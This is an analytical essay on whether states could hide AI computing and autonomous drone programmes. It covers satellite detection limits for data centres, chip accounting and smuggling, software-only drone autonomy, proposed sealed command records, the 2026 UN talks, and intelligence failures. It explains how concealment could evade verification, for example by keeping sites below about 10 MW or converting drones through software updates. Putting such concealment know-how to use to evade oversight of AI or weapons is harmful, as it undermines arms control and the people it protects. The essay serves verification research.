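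Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed that xAI had 35 gas turbines in Memphis, although it had permission for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A state can stop foreign aircraft from flying over its territory to take such photographs, but it can't stop a satellite.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts struggle to determine the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity, though they cannot show chips indoors. Epoch AI's work has since weakened the objection about power, at least where the cooling equipment is visible. Heim and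 Pilz still seem right about the chips. Analysts can infer the type of chip from purchases when they know who owns the building, but they may not know who owns a secret site.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built software in 2025 that identifies which buildings in satellite images are data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every test site with a capacity above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

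Finding data centres across a whole country is harder than finding every large one in a test, because false alarms can far outnumber real sites. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are data centres, and a classifier recognises all 1,000 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 11,000 buildings, and about 10,000 of them will be false alarms. Analysts could check 11,000 buildings by hand, but a slightly worse classifier or a larger country would give them much more work.

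Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper explains why detection gets much harder below about 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers or large chiller plants normally found at much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't have this mismatch between floor area and cooling equipment.

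| H100-equivalents | Power of the computers | Usual cooling | Ordinary sites with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, large supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

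Electricity records can help investigators find a data centre because it draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also run around the clock, and foreign investigators would need the electricity company's cooperation to get its records. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An investigator could visit every site above 10 MW, but hardly every site above 0.1 MW. Instruments that pick up the vibration or noise of cooling machinery have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

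Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents for unconcealed sites is based mainly on a single test by Clymer. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The effect of concealment is even less certain, because little public research exists on it and intelligence agencies may have better detection methods.

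Past AI models suggest what a state could do with a site in that range. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents. xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, on about 100,000. A hidden site could therefore have enough computing power to repeat the most advanced training of one to three years ago, but only a fraction of the million or more H100-equivalents at the largest sites of 2026. Even the bottom of the range may be plenty for a state that wants software to steer and coordinate drones.

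One extra data centre is also hard to notice in a country that already has many. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China, with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, and notes that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. A secret 130 MW site would add about half a percent to the mapped total.

### Counting the chips

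Chip accounting avoids the problem of finding buildings. If analysts know how many chips the world has produced and can trace most of them to an owner, the remainder limits what an unknown owner could be hiding:

hidden chips ≤ chips produced − chips traced.

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips and has traced 15.7 million of them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China but cannot name the company that has them. The other 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

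A million chips is about 5% of the total, comparable to the whole of Colossus 2. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A was lower, at 1.5%, because it assumed both countries would open their records. A million chips would be hard to hide in one place, but accounting alone does not rule out a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

The calculation also treats a chip as traced once analysts know which company owns it, but a government may be able to use a domestic company's chips whenever it wants. Chips that Epoch AI correctly assigns to Huawei could be in use on a secret military project. The limit therefore applies only to chips whose owners are unknown, and a state could have access to many more.

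Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continues and analysts keep losing track of 5% of the total, the missing amount will more than triple every year. But a fixed stock of hidden chips that makes up 5% of the world's capacity today would make up less than 0.5% after two years of such growth. A state that wanted its secret computing to keep pace for decades would have to buy or make new chips repeatedly, and each batch would give others another chance to notice.

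### Smuggling to China

Chip smuggling tests how well chip accounting works when buyers hide their purchases. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

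Epoch AI estimated this figure using evidence from both ends of the trade. For the export end, it collected indictments and press reports about chips that had gone missing or that middlemen had allegedly diverted. These chips add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own count found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing these two numbers, which differ by about 50,000, is a form of chip accounting for a single firm. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and chips missing from a data centre have not necessarily gone to China.

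The researchers then had to guess how much smuggling nobody has discovered. Their median assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have found a quarter of it. Their range runs from 10% to 80%, so their highest estimate of total smuggling is eight times their lowest.

Epoch AI estimated the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between them is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both.

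The trade visible in customs and procurement records is much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes had also bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about half a year. At that price, roughly $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain fewer than 450 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are most useful for showing how buyers get the chips, including through small orders inside larger contracts and resale through neighbouring countries.

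A newsletter article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, combines smuggled chips with every other source:

| Source of China's computing power | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
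| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on how much computing Chinese AI models need, gave nearly the same total. But the estimate is sensitive to individual pieces of news. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

For anyone looking for a secret programme, the width of these ranges matters more than the medians, because a government could divert 100,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to a hidden data centre and the national total would still fall well within the margin of error. A government that rented chips abroad would not need a hidden building, but the foreign company would have a record of the customer and might become suspicious. Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's support. ChinaTalk notes uncertainty about how well large clusters of them work, and its count does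 not subtract chips that have burned out.

### Could a state make its own chips in secret?

A state with its own hidden chip factory would not need to smuggle chips, and the factory's output would make the accounting unreliable, because it depends on knowing how many chips the world has produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a hidden factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. The supply chain depends on very few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that sits beside them, and only ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

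Engineers at the secret laboratory in Shenzhen are trying to build a replacement for ASML's chipmaking machines. Reuters reports that their prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The team tried and failed to match that size, then built a much larger machine to get enough power. By December 2025 it could generate the right kind of light, but its optics were not as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, although people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, but it had no existing machine to copy.

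The project shows that a state can hide the chip industry's hardest machine to build while there is only one, in a single building. In satellite images, a factory containing a lithography prototype looks like any other. Huawei, which coordinates much of the wider effort, isolates its teams so that they don't know what the others are doing. Staff on semiconductor teams often sleep at work during the week. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components, with a camera filming each desk.

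Production at a useful scale would be much harder to hide. The wider programme already involves thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across China. It gets parts from old ASML machines and second-hand dealers, sometimes through companies that mask the buyer, and it uses restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. A factory would need several lithography machines, a steady supply of spare parts, and many other kinds of equipment. Each additional supplier could leak information. But a state that plans over decades could wait until its own industry made most of this equipment, and investigators would then learn much less from foreign sales records.

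High-speed memory is a bottleneck as well as lithography. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output of AI computing would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total production at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. With chips this scarce, a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 11% of all the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count, and the companies that did not get those chips might well complain.

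Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe Huawei's data centre at Horinger as one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity, but estimate that it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. A secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be larger than Horinger and, using the same chips as Horinger, would need about 270 MW.

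Nobody has tried to hide Horinger. An official ceremony marked the start of work in October 2023, and images show that builders demolished villages to make room. Epoch AI could therefore follow the construction building by building. It judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because of coloured smears over the cooling fans. Many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. In March 2026, water vapour above some of its cooling towers suggested that the building was still in use. A second building had its towers by then, but it showed no vapour and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

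These signs would also be visible at a secret data centre if it used the same kind of cooling and someone looked. But Cottier and Bye think the Horinger campus probably serves many users, and the photographs would look the same if one of them were a team training software for armed drones.

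## Drones and robots whose autonomy is hidden in software

Engineers can train software to steer a drone and choose its targets, then load that software onto machines that are already publicly known. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may have the same airframe, camera, radio and explosive charge.

### One machine, two ways to fly it

In a remotely piloted drone, a camera sends video by radio to a pilot, who recognises a target and steers towards it. A small onboard computer called the flight controller turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds. In an autonomous drone, software does the pilot's job. A neural network trained on labelled pictures picks out objects in each frame of video, a tracking program follows one of them, and another program checks whether it fits the description of a target. The software then sends the flight controller the same kind of commands a pilot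 would send.

This takes very little computing. A small open-source network for recognising objects has about three million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill 6 megabytes, about as much as two phone photographs. The network performs about nine billion operations on each frame, so at 30 frames a second it needs

9 billion × 30 = 270 billion operations per second.

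A hobbyist's computer board that went on sale for $249 in 2024 can in theory do 67 trillion operations a second. Military software has to cope with smoke, darkness and camouflage, so it would probably need a larger network, but the board has plenty of spare computing power for one.

| Part | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous drone | Can an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe, camera, explosive | Needed | Needed | No, they can be identical |
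| Onboard processor | Often present, to avoid obstacles | Usually needed | Only by opening the drone, and its presence proves little |
| Control link | Needed throughout | Optional | Sometimes, during a flight |
| Targeting software | Absent or switched off | Present | Only by reading the memory |
| Pictures of targets for training | Not needed | Needed | Only through the developers |

The government can also change the software after the factory has delivered the drone. Suppose satellites and informants establish that a state has 10,000 armed drones, all of them remotely piloted. If 100 technicians each need five minutes to update a drone, they can convert the whole force in

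10,000 × 5 ÷ 100 = 500 minutes,

or a little over eight hours. Iraq's calutrons, by contrast, needed years of building work that somebody could have photographed.

A count from outside therefore gives only an upper limit on how many drones are autonomous. In this force, the number could be anything from zero to 10,000, and it could change between satellite passes. The limit still helps a rival plan its defences, because a software update cannot add drones to the force.

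A cautious rival could treat every armed drone as autonomous. The START I treaty of 1991 used a similar rule for nuclear missiles. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and both sides counted that number regardless of how many a particular missile carried. For drones, such a rule would remove the need to inspect code, but it would also remove a reason for restraint, since a government that kept people in control of its drones would get no credit for it.

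### Sealed records of who gave the order

The best-known plan for checking a ban on autonomous weapons is *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written by two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Gubrud and Altmann accept that a treaty could not rely on reading code. Some remotely controlled weapons can already find and track targets and need only a human "go" signal to attack. The two physicists write that making such weapons fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They consider it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, and expect governments to reject any attempt to do so as far too intrusive.

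A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be easy to check, they point out, because most such vehicles have no room for one. But states that depend on armed drones would hardly agree to it. Gubrud and Altmann would instead let states keep remotely controlled weapons and require proof, after any suspicious attack, that a person had ordered it. The proof would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
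2. A device on the console calculates a hash of the record, a short code that works as a digital seal, and stores it with the exact time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its design is open to everyone.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and times and check that nobody has tampered with the boxes.
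5. If another state alleges an autonomous attack, the accused state hands over its record. The inspectors calculate the hash again and compare it with the one they collected.

A hash reveals nothing about the battle, so a state can hand it over without disclosing its tactics. But if anyone later changes a single bit of the record, the hash will no longer match. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered record produces the same hash is about 1 in 2^256, or 1 in 10^77. The times of the command and the shot provide another check, because a command that came after the shot cannot have caused it.

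The seal proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator who approves every target the software suggests after glancing at it for half a second would also leave a flawless record. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid this by requiring the commander to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could perhaps enforce that rule by checking how long the operator had looked at the screen, but only in cases that led to an inquiry.

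Another difficulty has arisen since 2013 because many drones now explode on their targets, which would destroy the glass box on the weapon. The box on the console would survive, but inspectors would lose their independent record of when the weapon fired.

The plan covers only registered weapons, which is its largest gap when a programme is undisclosed. Drones in a secret depot would have no glass boxes, and inspectors would not know that any were missing. The missing boxes would become evidence only after the state had used the drones.

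*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2014) argues that inspectors could verify a ban by checking for human control, although a cockpit or a radio link does not rule out autonomy. Records of that control would deter states from using autonomous weapons, and national intelligence should reveal any forbidden activity large enough to be a strategic threat. This is because, according to the 2013 paper, powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive tests in autonomous mode, which would be difficult to hide.

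That argument seems stronger for swarms, whose machines must coordinate in the air, than for single drones. An autonomous test flight with a supervisor at the console can look just like a remotely piloted one. Developers can also do far more in simulation than they could in 2013.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) supports the pessimistic half of the argument. It finds that a state's own satellites and other sensors have limited ability to detect violations that exist only in software. On-site inspections give more assurance, but the host has to agree to them. Checks built into hardware could give more still, though they would not cover equipment already in service. Gubrud and Altmann's boxes would have the same problem, because somebody would have to fit them to every drone already in stock.

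*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a limit on frontier models made for military purposes and notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. It adds that a state trying to avoid detection would cheat wherever the checks are weakest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a forbidden large training run but a 5% chance of catching a small targeting program, a state hiding autonomous drones would choose the small program and face a 5% chance of being caught.

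### The UN talks in 2026

No treaty requires sealed records or specifically limits autonomous weapons. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement, including a description of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description, which covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Because the description says "capable", it would seem to cover a drone whose autonomous mode is switched off. It is less clear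 whether it covers a drone that needs an update before it can operate autonomously.

Another difficulty, according to Sari, is that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination of machines in a military network is the weapon. One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. An inspector told to count autonomous weapons would have trouble deciding what counts as one.

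The experts' drafts left each government to check its own weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, but did not provide for outside inspection. Under such a rule, a government that installed a secret autonomous mode would review it itself.

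The final wording was weaker in places. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting, records Austria's delegate complaining that the text had lost important paragraphs after last-minute demands from a few delegations. Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control. If each state chooses its own method, a common system of sealed records is impossible.

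Support for international controls is nevertheless broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The chair, Peru's ambassador, wanted states to begin negotiating and finish a draft treaty by 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference instead gave the experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the technology.

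A state that secretly builds autonomous drones in 2026 therefore has no duty under this convention to report them. Its depots would not legally be undeclared sites, and no other party could demand a challenge inspection. Governments are already using such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes them as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

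### What still shows

A state has to build drones before it can update them, but production is now so large that this requirement does little to limit a hidden reserve. Ukrainian officials said their country made more than two million drones in 2024. In a country with that output, a secret reserve of 10,000 would be less than half a percent of one year's production.

Purchases of parts provide a little more evidence of how the drones will fly. Both versions use the same motors and batteries, but onboard processors and thermal cameras are expensive enough that a manufacturer would rather not fit them without a reason. If a factory that bought one processor for every ten drones begins to buy one for each, it probably plans to run more software on board, though that software might only help the drones avoid trees.

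Flight tests of large aircraft are the easiest to notice because they need runways and hangars. China has a remote test airbase near Lop Nur, a dried-up lake in the Xinjiang desert. *China's Area 51 Is Undergoing A Massive Expansion* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that construction there has accelerated sharply, and that large new hangars suggest a specific type of aircraft may soon arrive. (Area 51 is the base in Nevada where the United States tested secret aircraft.) An analyst can measure a hangar's doors to work out the widest wings that would fit through them, but cannot tell from the doors whether a pilot on board, an operator on the ground or software will fly the aircraft. Small drones need no runway, so a state can test them on an ordinary army range or inside a large building.

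Radio signals can help show whether software is steering a drone. A remotely piloted drone usually sends video back throughout its flight, and its pilot keeps sending commands. If a drone keeps manoeuvring towards a moving target after someone jams its link, software is probably steering it. Radio silence alone is weaker evidence, since some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, and others follow a route programmed before take-off. Nor does an active link prove that a person is flying the drone, because an autonomous drone can keep its link open for a supervisor to watch, and software running at the ground station can send commands by radio as a human pilot would.

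The number of pilots may be a better clue. Remotely piloted attack drones generally need one pilot each while they are in the air. If a state has 10,000 drones and trains only 500 pilots, it can fly them in batches of 500. But if its exercises rehearse launching all of them at once, software must fly at least

1 − 500 ÷ 10,000 = 95%

of them. Pilot schools, simulators and large exercises are hard to hide for long, so a rival could compare the number of pilots with the number of drones. A state could train more pilots than it needed to disguise the mismatch, but those pilots would cost money and know something about the force.

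#### Public tenders

Software can leave a trace when an army buys it from outside suppliers. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for bids. McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the three years to April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

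One document is a request for a system to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Satellites could not have revealed this. In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for tasks including analysing flight paths and comparing images. Other requests named commercial hardware, such as drones from DJI and robotic dogs from Unitree.

The PLA also requests American chips by name. In May 2025 one of its research laboratories requested sixteen export-restricted Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, far too few for outsiders to find by looking for cooling towers. A July 2024 request sought 10 million core-hours on another organisation's supercomputer, with access to older Nvidia chips. That is about six weeks of computing on 10,000 processor cores, and it would require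 no new building.

McFaul and Bresnick say that the documents cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses or how widely it has adopted military AI. A request doesn't prove that anyone delivered the goods, and the documents leave out whatever the PLA buys in secret or makes itself. The documents are good evidence that the PLA wants AI to coordinate uncrewed vehicles. They cannot show whether it also has a programme it never advertises. But McFaul and Bresnick also find that the PLA relies increasingly on civilian technology, and the people running a secret programme that did the same would have to tell some companies what they needed.

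### Hardware that went unnoticed until its first use

In three recent operations, a state placed weapons inside hostile territory and the other side did not notice in time. Most details come from the attackers and from anonymous officials, who had reasons to exaggerate their skill.

| Operation | What was hidden | For how long | Why the target missed it | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
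| Israeli pagers and radios in Lebanon, September 2024 | Explosives inside working devices | Pagers about seven months, some radios reportedly nine years | The devices worked, and the buyer trusted the supply chain | None reported |
| Ukrainian attack on Russian airbases, 1 June 2025 | 117 small drones in lorries | About 18 months from first planning | The cargo looked like ordinary freight | Took over some drones that lost their signal |
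| Israeli drones launched inside Iran, 13 June 2025 | Drones and other weapons | Months of smuggling, after longer planning | Agents brought in parts among ordinary goods | Helped choose targets; its role on the drones is not public |

Israel sold Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, pagers and radios rigged to explode, using companies that concealed the real seller. Hezbollah reportedly put some of the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. The explosions killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Although the devices were not autonomous, the case shows how little an owner may learn from holding a device and using it every day. Foreign observers who have only photographs of a drone know much less about it, and even weighing or scanning the drone would not reveal a hidden program.

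Ukraine's operation came closer to AI-directed hardware. Its security service smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation's office in Russia was next door to a branch of the FSB, the Russian security service. The drones struck bombers at bases as far as Siberia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps half of those.

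Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones had its own operator, which suggests that people did most of the flying. The security service added that when some drones lost their signal, AI software completed the mission along a planned route. The same drone could therefore start a flight under a pilot's control and finish it without one. A Russian officer who found the lorries the day before could have counted every drone without learning that they could do this.

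Israel's drones in Iran attacked missile launchers near Tehran at the start of a much larger air campaign. Within days the Iranian authorities reported finding workshops and vehicles that Israeli agents had used. They had presumably driven past some of these for months, and became suspicious of them only once they knew what to look for.

Unlike these operations, a decades-long programme could keep its drones at home, where the police would guard the depots instead of searching for them, and it wouldn't have to smuggle anything across a hostile border. But a force of 10,000 drones would be about 85 times as large as Ukraine's and would need far more builders, guards and mechanics. The 2025 attacks also had a planned end. Ukraine had to keep its secret until 1 June and published videos of the attack the same day, whereas a state building a reserve may not know when it will want to use it.

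The nine-year-old radios are the best evidence that a weapon can go unnoticed for years, but they were simple devices, and Hezbollah itself maintained them. Drones age faster because their batteries lose capacity even in storage and their software needs updates to recognise the rival's new aircraft and vehicles. If the batteries last five years, a depot with 10,000 drones needs 2,000 new sets a year.

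## How intelligence services miss or misread the evidence

A depot that buys 2,000 sets of drone batteries a year leaves invoices. These reveal a secret programme only if an intelligence service looks for them, obtains them and works out what they mean, and a government then believes the conclusion. Some secret programmes lasted for years after rivals had the evidence on file, because analysts misunderstood it or governments did not believe them.

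### From a request to a warning

Intelligence work starts with tasking, when officials tell an agency what to look for. Satellites, agents and linguists are scarce, so a subject nobody asks about gets little attention. The *China AI Power Report Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would require annual reports to Congress on China's advanced AI and its supply chains, which would keep agencies looking even without a crisis to prompt them.

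Officials also tend to ask about the methods their own side would use. This helped Iraq conceal its calutrons, since few people expected anyone to revive an obsolete technique. The same could happen with AI. Mike Kuiken of the US-China Commission told The Washington Times in May 2025 that export controls push Chinese engineers towards methods that American laboratories, which have more chips, may not be trying.

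Collection, the gathering of photographs, messages, records and informants' reports, fails when a target leaves few traces or the collectors are busy with other targets. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) gives two American examples. The United States missed the early construction of Syria's reactor, and it did not know that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in 1977 until Moscow told it.

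Analysts then have to turn fragments into a judgement. Sometimes there are too many fragments, as with the satellite images of India's test site in 1998. Sometimes the judgement is sound but gives false comfort. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German estimates, describes a 1969 report on India in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric nuclear test, and more for a full-scale underground one. The committee added that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice, and probably hide the preparations for some time. In May 1974 India exploded a device underground and called it peaceful, and the British government did not get six months' warning. The committee's caveat was right, but a minister who remembered only the promise would have felt safe.

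Finally, leaders have to believe the warning. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts blames the worst intelligence failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, and less on analysts who overlook relevant data.

A chain of four steps is weaker than any one of them. If each step works four times in five, independently of the others, a warning gets through only

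0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

of the time. Making one step perfect raises this only to 51%, and it is hard to know which step to repair. *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs*, a thesis on how the United States failed to predict the first Soviet, Chinese and North Korean tests, found different failures in each case.

### Signals, noise and expectations

In her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter described how hard it is for analysts to separate signals from noise. Signals are evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and in some of these Tokyo asked about ships in Pearl Harbor. But Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in Manila, Panama and other ports. The messages that mattered were easy to pick out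 after the attack, but before it they were a few among thousands that pointed in many directions.

The civilian drone trade would be the noise that obscures evidence of a hidden drone force. An analyst who learned of the force in 2045 might find the pattern obvious in twenty years of motor orders, job advertisements and closed airspace, but in 2030 each of these would have had an ordinary explanation.

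Analysts decide between such explanations partly by what they already believe. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied these errors for decades, argued that people fit new information into existing beliefs, and that they could hardly make sense of it otherwise. Probability theory has a rule for how much a belief should count:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the programme exists ÷ chance of it if not).

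Suppose a government closes a desert range for a month, and such a closure is ten times as likely if the government is testing secret drones as if it isn't. An analyst who had put the chance of secret drone tests at 1% should now put it at 9%, and a colleague who began at 50% should go to 91%. They still disagree, but neither has made a mistake, and enough further evidence would bring their estimates close together.

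Jervis worried that analysts would use a belief to decide what the evidence is. The second analyst may take the closure for an obvious weapons test, when it is only a closure, and then treat this "test" as further proof, which counts the belief twice. If the analyst also reads a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, nothing the other state does can reduce the suspicion.

Different assumptions can lead experts to different answers from much the same material. Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union could build. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence and made more accurate estimates, although they did poorly on shorter-range Soviet missiles.

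Experience in national security does not seem to cure overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The great majority were overconfident, and they were especially prone to false positives, such as believing that something exists when it does not. The fault appears correctable, but it is dangerous in people looking for something rare.

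### Why most alarms are false

The false alarms that hamper a search for data centres get worse when there is only one site to find. Imagine that analysts have a list of 10,000 buildings, one of which is a secret drone factory. Their test flags 95% of real factories and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. With 9,999 innocent buildings, that makes about 100 false alarms, so the chance that a flagged building is the real factory is

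0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

A second source of evidence changes this dramatically if its errors have nothing to do with those of the first. The analysts might check satellite images against purchase records, for example, and keep only the buildings that both methods flag. With the same error rates for every source, the results are:

| Sources that must agree | Chance of flagging the real factory | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged building is real |
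|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a second source reduces false alarms but raises the risk of missing a real factory from 5% to about 10%. A service that requires three sources avoids nearly all false alarms but misses one real factory in seven.

These gains disappear quickly if the sources share their errors. Two informants may have heard the same rumour, and a civilian factory with unusually tight security may look suspicious to every observer. If half of the 100 false alarms have a cause that always misleads both sources, about 50 survive the second check, and the chance that a flagged building is real rises only to about 2%, whereas analysts who assumed the sources' errors were independent would put it at 47%.

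### Germany, Kumchang-ri and Iraq

Real services have made both kinds of error, and a failure to respond can look like a failure to notice.

| Case | What observers had | What they did or concluded | What was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–1935 | Inspectors' reports, press reports, a speech in parliament | Took little action | Banned weapons and a growing air force |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea, 1998–2000 | Signs of a large excavation | Suspected a nuclear plant | Empty tunnels |
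| Iraq, 2002 | A history of deception, ambiguous purchases, unreliable informants | Concluded that weapons programmes were active | Missile work, but no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. An Allied commission inspected the country to enforce these terms. Germany began planning to rearm almost at once, according to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Spying on the Reich*, a history of the spying against Germany. The Soviet Union helped long before Hitler came to power. The German army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, from the mid-1920s until 1933.

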